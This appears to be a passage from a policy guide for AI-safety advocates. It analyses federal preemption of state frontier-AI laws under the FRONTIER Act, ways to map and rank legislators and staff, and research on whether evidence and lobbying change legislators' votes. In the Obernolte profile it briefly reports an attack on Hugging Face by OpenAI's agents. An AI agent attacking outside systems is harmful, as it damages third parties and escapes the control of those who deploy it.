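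The states also worried about the line between developing a model and using it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that makes a company retrain its chatbot before release might not. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the clause to get courts to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's office confirmed that the freeze would reach beyond the frontier laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the office named a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content.

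### The July bill: narrower, but permanent

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk;
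- outside audits and verification;
- incident reporting.

States keep their laws of general application, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and rules on what state governments buy. The training-data law would probably survive this version, because the disclosures it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. But section 9 has no expiry date, and at least within those three areas it is ceiling preemption, in which federal law sets the most a state may require.

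The federal duties are stricter than the states' in several ways. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does now. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million a day per violation. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, then under renewable orders of up to 90 days each. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue to enforce most of the duties.

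The bill also changes which companies count as large frontier developers. A company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. That would cover many well-funded laboratories that earn too little to meet the states' $500 million revenue test. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

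### Would Illinois's audit rule survive?

A developer that Illinois will require to have a yearly audit from 2028 could also be a large developer under the federal bill. For example, it would be one if it earned $2 billion a year and had spent $3 billion on AI development over the past three years.

The July bill would almost certainly preempt the Illinois rule, which is a state requirement that applies specifically to AI developers and subjects their management of catastrophic risk to an outside check. Section 9 expressly covers that subject, and none of the exceptions applies. Illinois's best argument would be that the duty is not "new" because the state enacted it in July 2026, before Congress acted. But section 9(b) also forbids states to "enforce" such duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 among the clause's targets.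 A court does not have to follow a sponsor's summary, but it would probably reach the same result.

The company would still be audited, because the federal bill requires a yearly compliance audit on nearly the same terms as Illinois's. A bigger problem is that California's framework duty, already in force, could be unenforceable for a year before the federal one replaced it. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, section 9 would apply immediately because it sets no later start date, but the company would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal safety framework and hire its first auditor.

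On 19 November Trahan proposed to replace the ceiling with a floor, which would leave more protective state laws standing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has published an outline but not the full text, so whether the Illinois rule would survive depends on details that are not public. If the federal audit requirement stays as it was in July, the federal and Illinois rules would be about equally strict for the company with $2 billion in revenue, and the outline does not settle whether a state rule that only matches the federal one would stand.

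Illinois's audit rule should survive for companies that must get an audit under state law but not under the federal bill, such as a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and only $700 million in AI spending over three years. For the very largest developers, the July bill also requires an assessment, at least every six months, of whether their precautions are adequate. Illinois's audit covers less than that assessment, so the state would lose little if a court set the audit rule aside for those developers.

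| | Federal audit | Illinois's yearly audit | Could Illinois pass a stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Every six months, for three years | Probably suspended for three years | Not until the freeze ended |
| July bill | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the very largest developers | Almost certainly displaced | No |
| November outline | Full text unpublished | Survives where it is stricter; unclear where it is equal | Yes |

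The last column matters most to an advocate. If a campaign won a quarterly audit requirement in Illinois, that requirement would bind the companies under a federal floor but have no effect under the July bill.

The three areas in which the July bill would override state law do not include limits on what companies may build. On a plain reading, the bill would stop California from cutting its deadline for reporting incidents to 48 hours, but not from capping recursive self-improvement or banning superintelligence. A court might still find that a cap or ban conflicted with the federal system of emergency orders, so a state could not count on its law surviving.

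### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption object to a "patchwork" of fifty sets of state rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if companies adopt AI faster, not savings on compliance. The figure therefore depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. The estimate does not come from an independent source. Wagener also made it before the FRONTIER Act existed and was considering state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence for displacing three laws whose heavier duties fall on a few very large companies. The same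 analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a better argument, which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify their users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States could also define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which rules apply to them. Schruers argued that these problems are hardest on small businesses, and that some may stop serving a state.

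Contradictions like these are a good reason for a national rule, but the three frontier laws do not yet conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized". A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois can satisfy all three, at some extra cost. The laws may diverge, however, because Governor Newsom's November proposals would give California its own testing and auditor rules, and other states may write different ones.

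Opponents of preemption argue that states can test ideas while Congress is stuck. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this, since it takes the 10^26 threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk from state law. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the July bill contains a very similar requirement. If Congress had imposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, it would have had far fewer state provisions to draw on.

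The other main argument is that AI changes quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who spoke on the same panel, criticised the three-year freeze by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His point applies even more to the July bill, which has no end date. California has already found its 2025 law too weak for the incidents of 2026. Congress could update a federal law just as fast, but its record on AI gives little reason to expect that.

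The two sides' positions on frontier models are closer than their slogans. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is the FRONTIER Act's stated purpose. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the bill, wants uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve direct conflicts.

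A strong federal law could well protect people better than three state laws, particularly if officials can suspend a dangerous model. But Congress could later weaken the federal duties, or officials could fail to enforce them, after the states have lost the power to step in. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, largely removes that risk. Companies would benefit much less from a floor, because they would still have to follow each state's stricter rules.

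### Where things stood in early December 2026

No federal statute preempted state AI laws, and the three frontier laws stood. In September, Obernolte had hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the bill by 1 December and might advance it without Obernolte because he had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

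The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a federal ceiling on state rules harder to pass. But they will lack the votes to end Senate debate on their own or to override a veto, and Trump has asked for a light national standard, not a minimum that states could exceed. In June, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved (Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and it still would after the election.

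Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would go far. Advocates can therefore expect new state laws to take effect in 2027, though the Justice Department may challenge them. While Congress is still drafting, a strict state law also gives federal sponsors a tested text to copy.

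## Which policymakers decide, and how can advocates find them?

A legislature may have well over a hundred members, but far fewer people usually decide what happens to an AI bill. Some can block it alone, such as a committee chair who never schedules a hearing, while most members only cast one vote. A policymaker map lists the people whose decisions a bill depends on, with each one's power, position and likely concerns. The method below comes from ordinary campaign practice rather than experiments.

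### Tracing the bill's path

A new bill will probably go to the same committees as earlier bills on the same subject, so the quickest way to start is to read an earlier bill's history. Suppose a volunteer wants California to cut the deadline for reporting AI safety incidents, which SB 53 set at 15 days, to 48 hours. The legislature's website lists the committees that heard SB 53, their votes, and every version of the text. The volunteer can use that history to work out who could stop or change the new bill at each step.

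| Step | Who can stop or change the bill | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Sponsor and the sponsor's staff | Earlier bills by the same member |
| Policy committee | Chair, committee members, committee staff | Hearing transcripts, committee votes, staff analyses |
| Budget committee | Chair and the staff who estimate costs | Cost estimates for similar bills |
| Floor vote | Leaders who control the calendar, undecided members | Roll calls, co-sponsor lists |
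| Second chamber | The same set of people again | The same records |
| Signature | Governor and the governor's counsel, the lawyer who advises on bills | Veto messages, signing statements |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, implementing agency | Testimony, letters to legislators, past lawsuits |

Budget staff are easy to overlook, but California's appropriations committees can hold back a costly bill with very little public debate. A 48-hour deadline, for example, might force the state's Office of Emergency Services to pay for weekend staff. Agencies can also ask for changes before a vote, as Illinois's emergency management agency did with SB 315. The governor's counsel matters most where the governor bargains over a bill after it passes, as in New York.

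Decision-making is more centralised in Britain, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. For advocates, the minister responsible for technology and the civil servants who draft the bill come first, followed by government whips (who organise the governing party's votes), select committee chairs and peers who might amend the bill in the Lords.

### Recording what each person has done

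Most of the evidence advocates need to map policymakers is free. The National Conference of State Legislatures keeps a database of state AI bills, and LegiScan and Open States publish votes. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is based on these three sources. Congress.gov covers federal bills. Anyone can search Hansard, the official record of debates in the UK Parliament, by a member's name, and Parliament also publishes members' votes, written questions and financial interests.

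Transcripts are particularly useful because they show what worries a member, which a vote does not. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model with moral views might stop US forces from taking lethal action. An advocate who recorded both men as "concerned about AI" would miss that Crane might support frontier safety rules, while McGuire may want AI models to refuse less.

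Each entry should therefore give the member's words, the date and a link, and keep the advocate's guesses separate. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have already done part of this work for the next Congress in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, which collects lawmakers' own statements about the AI and technology investigations they plan.

### Ranking by power and openness

Scoring each person from 0 to 3 on power and on openness is enough. For power, someone who can stop the bill alone scores 3, one of a few people whose choice could change the result scores 2, someone with an ordinary vote scores 1, and someone with no formal role scores 0. For openness, a past sponsor of a similar bill scores 3, a member who has voiced the relevant worry scores 2, one who objects to a particular clause scores 1, and one opposed in principle scores 0.

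The two scores should stay separate. Multiplying them would give a hostile committee chair a score of 3 × 0 = 0 and put that chair at the bottom of the list, even though the chair could kill the bill.

John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, would have scored about 1 on both measures in May 2026, because his party was in the minority and he had complained that SB 315 let anyone serve as an auditor. But his objection was specific and easy to meet, and he voted for the amendment that dealt with it. A policymaker who scores low on openness may have an objection that is easy to resolve, which is one reason to record the objection as well as the score.

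Advocates who look only at formal power also miss legislators whom colleagues consult. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a plan to send AI research to state legislators trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, on the theory that other members trust them on technical subjects. The idea is plausible, but the page reports no results.

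### The staff who handle the bill

Many of the people advocates need to find are unelected staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. By Orpheus's account, the chief of staff usually has the most influence in an office, followed by the legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and finally interns and fellows. The order varies, since a member may trust an intern who knows the subject. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who are easier to reach than a chief of staff and are often the first to read up on a new issue.

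Most offices lacked the capacity or desire to lead on AI. About 10% said their member was very interested and might introduce a bill or play a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move legislation, and thought finding them was most of the trip's value.

That is one advocate's impression, from a time when AI was new to nearly every office, and staffers are polite to visitors. Orpheus found no trait that predicted which staffers would be sympathetic, such as party or region, though four people are too few to reveal a pattern. Public records help identify who has power, but an advocate may have to hold meetings to learn who is receptive.

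Committee staff deserve their own entries in an advocate's list of policymakers, because they write the analyses that members read before a vote and often stay when a chair leaves. In state legislatures, where many members have few aides or no aides with technical training, one committee analyst may be the only person who reads the whole bill.

### Allies, undecided members or opponents?

Advocates who can meet only a few policymakers have to choose between those who already agree with them and those who might be persuaded. Political scientists disagree about which group lobbyists mostly target and which approach works.

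Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbying mainly helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited time, staff and expertise. A lobbyist offers research, draft text and political intelligence that are useful only for the lobbyist's issue. Progress on that issue then takes less of the legislator's time and staff effort, so the legislator works on it more without changing their views.

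Suppose an office has 30 free hours a month and spends 20 of them on housing, which leaves 10 for an amendment on AI audits that needs 30. The office will drop the amendment even if the member likes it. If a nonprofit does 20 hours of the research and drafting, the office can do the remaining 10. The same help would not sway a member who opposes audits, because that member does not want the amendment however little work it takes. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on allies, and that their work will change how hard legislators try more than how they vote.

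The rival view is that lobbyists persuade legislators. Legislators are often unsure what a bill would do or how voters would react to it, and a lobbyist may have information that resolves the uncertainty. On this view, lobbying a firm supporter is mostly a waste of time. David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) that groups lobby friendly legislators mainly to counter the other side's lobbying, and they found support for this in the 1987 Senate fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court.

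More of the evidence on whom lobbyists contact favours the subsidy theory. Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found in a 1963 study of trade policy that lobbyists worked largely as assistants to legislators on their own side. Marie Hojnacki and David Kimball (1998) found that groups lobbying congressional committees also turned mainly to allies, although groups with strong ties to a member's district were more willing to approach others. But contact is weak evidence of effect, since lobbyists may contact allies because allies are easier to reach.

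The AI cases involve both help with legislative work and persuasion. Many of the staffers who met Orpheus asked for draft legislation, as a short-staffed office would. Curran's case looks more like persuasion, but the sponsor changed the bill to suit him, so he may not have changed his mind.

Which legislators to approach probably depends on the stage. Before a bill exists, an advocate needs a champion who will sponsor it and put time and reputation into it. The subsidy theory describes what that person lacks. Near a vote, winning a majority matters more. If a committee has 13 members, with five in favour, four against and four undecided, the sponsor needs two of the undecided members. Extra help for the five supporters will pass the bill only if they use it to persuade colleagues, who may well trust another member more than a visitor. Opponents are worth meeting if they object to only one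 clause or might agree not to fight hard. Meeting a member who rejects any regulation of AI is a poor use of a volunteer's time unless that member controls the calendar.

### How much does party predict?

Party is the easiest thing to record when mapping policymakers, and a beginner may rely on it too heavily. Parinandi and colleagues identified 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls. Two people read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. Most of the other bills concerned economic development.

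Democrats had an estimated 99.8% probability of voting yes on consumer protection bills, compared with 84% for Republicans. The researchers found no consistent difference between the parties on the other bills. Members of the committee responsible for a consumer protection bill were somewhat more likely to support it. Votes on AI became more partisan over the period, and by the final year they divided the parties more than the average vote did.

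Even so, 84% is high, and most of the Republicans in the data voted for AI consumer protection once a bill reached the floor. The figure is high partly because leaders seldom call a vote they expect to lose, so opposition that kills a bill in committee never appears in a roll call. An advocate who studied only floor votes would conclude that nearly all legislators support these bills.

Parinandi called the study "already dated" in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) because its data end before ChatGPT's release. They also end before any state considered a frontier safety bill like SB 1047. Party still seems to matter a little in the final votes on those bills. In the Illinois Senate, Republicans cast all five votes against SB 315, but at least 12 Republicans supported it, since it received 52 votes and Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats. The largest AI companies' support may have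 made the bill easier to support, and a few such votes cannot replace a study of all the roll calls since 2022.

### The map after the November 2026 elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173. Even if every Democratic senator backed an AI bill, its sponsors would need four Republicans to end debate. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold 259 House seats, about 31 House Republicans. Republicans who are open to AI rules therefore matter more to advocates seeking a federal law than the size of the Democratic majority suggests.

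The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on catastrophic risk, is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and many of its companion bills went to the Science Committee. Saxena reports that the original draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The sponsors split it so that each part went to the committee responsible for its subject, which meant fewer chairs could hold up any one part. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts before a floor vote. Committee chairs will change when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

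Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is in line to chair the Science Committee and lists AI among her legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. She also sits on the House Democrats' five-member AI commission with Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer and Frank Pallone. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* criticises the commission over its members' industry funding.

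Party leaders may still assign AI to a new committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader on 1 December after defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Until the leaders decide, advocates should treat the existing chairs as the decision-makers.

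Advocates are also trying to influence who those chairs will be. More than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee leadership only to members who favour binding rules, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

**The states.** Democrats flipped six governorships, which gives them 30, their first majority since 2011. They took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Parinandi and colleagues found that states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, but the link was statistically weak. Full control also doesn't guarantee a strict law, since the governors of California and New York forced sponsors to accept lighter duties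 when Democrats already governed both states. For a newly elected governor, the entries for counsel and agency heads will stay blank until appointments begin. A brief meeting may be easier to get early than in the middle of the session.

Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members. Seven of them are Republicans, including three from Utah. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) calls their membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

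A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot hold up a bill or send one to the floor. This one plans to endorse bills, brief members after serious AI incidents and connect congressional offices with outside experts, which makes it a natural way for advocates to reach members. Members who sit on none of the relevant committees can also take part. But membership is a poor guide to a member's position on a particular clause. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who both joined, disagree about whether federal law should override stricter state rules.

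### A full profile: Jay Obernolte

Obernolte is a California Republican with unusual technical knowledge. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a sympathetic commentary column in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he has a master's degree in AI, founded a video game company and built a fortune of nearly $100 million. He has Trump's endorsement and voted against certifying the 2020 election results. An advocate looking only at that political record might have scored him low on openness.

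His early statements on AI would have suggested the same conclusion. In 2024 he chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. That April, he told Politico that requiring licences for frontier AI was "the wrong path" and that AI's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". Politico reported that he had already spent months talking with IBM and its allies, who were lobbying against strict rules.

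At a January 2026 hearing he chaired, Obernolte called for "a federal lane" and "a state lane", according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). He wanted Congress to act first in defining the boundary between them. His opening statement stressed American leadership and competition with China (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

That June, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. It would write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law, building on recommendations from Obernolte's task force, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, and Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

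In September he and nine other members urged House leaders to take up AI safety bills immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Their letter was dated the day after Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

News of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents broke in the same week that he introduced the bill, but the attack can't have been the bill's origin, because the June draft already contained audits and other duties for frontier developers. The attack may still have strengthened his resolve or won him co-sponsors. Earlier events may also have influenced him. By April, members of Congress were openly worrying about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too capable at hacking for general release.

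A bargain over state laws explains more of Obernolte's record. He has consistently wanted a national standard, and told the Los Angeles Times that nobody should want 50 different state requirements for a product. Attempts to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal duties failed in 2025. Offering strict federal duties was a sensible way to attract Democratic votes, whatever he thought about the risk.

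Outside groups also supplied ideas. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed and promoted the independent verification model that the bill relies on, and thanks the sponsors for incorporating improvements from across the field. If Fathom's account of its own influence is right, it fits the subsidy theory better than persuasion, because it concerns what went into the bill, not whether Obernolte wanted one.

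Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, made a similar shift. He too told Politico in 2024 that he was unconvinced Congress must crack down on advanced models, and in 2026 he introduced a bill with Moran to let the government shut dangerous ones down. Because Lieu and Obernolte belong to different parties, their shift in the same direction suggests a common cause, such as the growing capabilities of AI models or the change in public mood. Obernolte's only explanation is that his bill was "a long time in the making", and the public record doesn't show which of these pressures mattered most.

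He may also have moved less than the headlines suggest. In 2024 he opposed licences for models, and the FRONTIER Act licenses auditors instead. A profile that records his position clause by clause makes this easier to see:

| Provision | Obernolte's recorded position |
|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models | Opposed in April 2024 |
| Outside audits of large developers | Supports; in both his June draft and his July bill |
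| Emergency power to suspend a model | Supports, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws stricter than the federal one | Would block them on disclosure, audits and incident reports; had not accepted Trahan's change by 1 December 2026 |

An advocate could therefore treat him as an ally on audits and as undecided or opposed on stricter state laws. He won re-election by only a few thousand votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (2026), and will lose his subcommittee chair when Democrats take over the House. But he may be more useful than most chairs in winning Republican votes and the president's signature. Advocates should update their map of policymakers in January to show both the lost chair and his possible influence with Republicans.

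## Does evidence change what legislators do?

Evidence can change what legislators do, but experiments have found more consistent effects on their attention and beliefs than on their support for bills. Political scientists study this with surveys and with field experiments, which are randomised trials on officials doing their ordinary work. A researcher gives information to some officials, chosen at random, and compares them with the rest. Because the choice is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from receiving the information.

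The outcomes range from opening a message to casting a vote, and they require increasing commitment from the legislator. An advocate who gets a click therefore can't assume that a vote will follow. An aide can click on a link in seconds without telling the member. Co-sponsoring a bill puts the member's name on it, and the member can lose donors or a seat over a vote.

### Opening a message

The experiment closest to this subject is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One story was about competition between the United States and China,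 and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar. The researchers concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information, so the gap is no reason to drop the fact sheet. Three of the six versions stressed economic and technological competition, and the other three stressed ethics. Schiff and Schiff report in their own summary of the study that legislators of both parties engaged equally with the two.

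These are relative increases, so they may amount to few extra responses. If 5% of offices had responded to the control email, for example, increases of 28% and 34% would raise the rate to 6.4% and 6.7%, or 14 to 17 more responses per thousand emails.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff could not randomise either trait, so something else about those states may explain the pattern. The legislatures with the fewest staff probably need outside information most, but they are less likely to respond to an advocate's email offering it.

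A click shows curiosity at most, because a legislator who plans to oppose a bill may also want to read about it, and a story may be more tempting to click than a link to an organisation's website. Even a story that attracts attention can reduce support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

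Advocates who test their own emails should also be wary of small differences. A webinar on the website of Quorum, whose software sends and tracks such emails, gives an example of two subject lines with open rates of 23% and 21%. To distinguish a gap that small from chance, a sender would need to send about 3,300 emails with each subject line, or 6,600 in total, which is enough to reach nearly every state legislator in the country.

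### Changing a belief

Elected officials seem to change their minds when they read good evidence, even if it is politically awkward for them. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers' beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence, whether it suited Democrats or Republicans better.

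Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured how much officials' beliefs change. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials could then learn what a real study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

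Officials who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it. An official who expected a gain of 10 points and then read a study that found 4 would typically settle on about 8. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but no more to studies from poorer countries than to American ones. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. On average, officials showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already thought.

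Both studies suggest that politicians respond to evidence. But the officials were answering a survey or a question on a tablet, where they lost nothing by accepting the evidence and no lobbyist was arguing the other side. Hjort and colleagues also measured these changes within minutes.

### Using research in a bill

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration connects researchers with the US Congress. Its organisers ask congressional offices what evidence they need, prepare a network of researchers to answer quickly, and keep the two sides in contact, according to Green, Crowley and Scott in *Federal use of research evidence*. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* reports that the most common requests were for reviews of ways to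 prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of research on its causes (23%).

Max Crowley and colleagues then tested the programme in a randomised trial in Congress, under way in 2019. Long, Green and colleagues developed two ways to measure research use in Congress, a survey that they gave to 80 congressional staff and a method of coding the text of bills (*Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*). The programme increased the use of research in bills on children and families, according to *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, which describes a version for the Texas legislature.

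This result fits the legislative subsidy theory but is weaker evidence of persuasion. Members can cite research selectively to support bills they had already decided to write, and most bills never become law. Child welfare also lacks an industry with billions of dollars at stake in the research findings.

### Co-sponsoring a bill

Political scientist Adam Zelizer has produced the best evidence that a briefing can win legislators' public support for a bill. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment with 76 of the 99 members of the lower house in an unnamed southern state, using 16 bills to help veterans. A staffer for the legislature's bipartisan veterans' caucus privately briefed each member on four of the bills, chosen at random. The staffer explained the problem, the change in the law and the cost, and told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

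Members co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6), or over 60% in relative terms. The effect was about the same whether or not a bill reached the floor. Every member would have heard of the bills that did, so members seem to have learned more from the briefings than that the bills existed.

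Advocates from outside the legislature may have less effect. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In 2016, in the legislature Zelizer had studied earlier, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes briefed members face to face on 16 bills. In a northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information on higher education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

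| Who lobbied, and how | Legislators | Public support measured by | Comparison group | Lobbied | Estimated effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, in person, 2016 | 81 | Co-sponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, two emails, 2016 | 210 | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, email and post, 2017 | 206 | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
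| Trade association president, email, 2018 | 196 | Tweets | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, and an estimate less than about two standard errors from zero may well be due to chance. None of the four lobbying efforts had a detectable effect. The college lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but gave only some of them the research, so his comparison measures only the effect of adding research to the request. In 2018, many colleges were lobbying the same legislators on student aid, so one more email may have made little difference.

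In the 2016 study of veterans' bills, a legislative staffer also briefed members, giving a separate group the same information as the advocate. Those members co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills on which he briefed them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But by chance, his briefings covered two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect to 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

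Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. The 2016 data alone aren't enough to show this, because the gap between the staffer and the advocate is about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4. The advocate's result does look poor compared with the previous year's briefings, because it is hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 3 points.

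Even so, the comparison rests on very few people. Zelizer says in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the meetings with about 75 legislators himself, on behalf of the caucus. Camp and colleagues describe the 2016 staffer as the same person who gave the earlier briefings. They therefore seem to have compared one volunteer with their co-author Zelizer, who may have been unusually good at explaining a bill.

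### Voting for a bill or adopting a policy

Zelizer's main evidence on votes comes from a single bill. Its sponsor had made a serious drafting error, and the staffer's briefing criticized the bill. About 93% of members without a briefing voted for it, and support was about 17 percentage points lower among those who had one (standard error 9 points). The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test but narrowly misses significance in the more usual two-sided test. Only about 19 members had the briefing, and Zelizer warns that he singled out this bill after the fact.

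The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings, and the bill passed. Some members may have based their votes on an error that no longer existed. An advocate who tells legislators about an error in a bill should also tell them when the sponsor corrects it.

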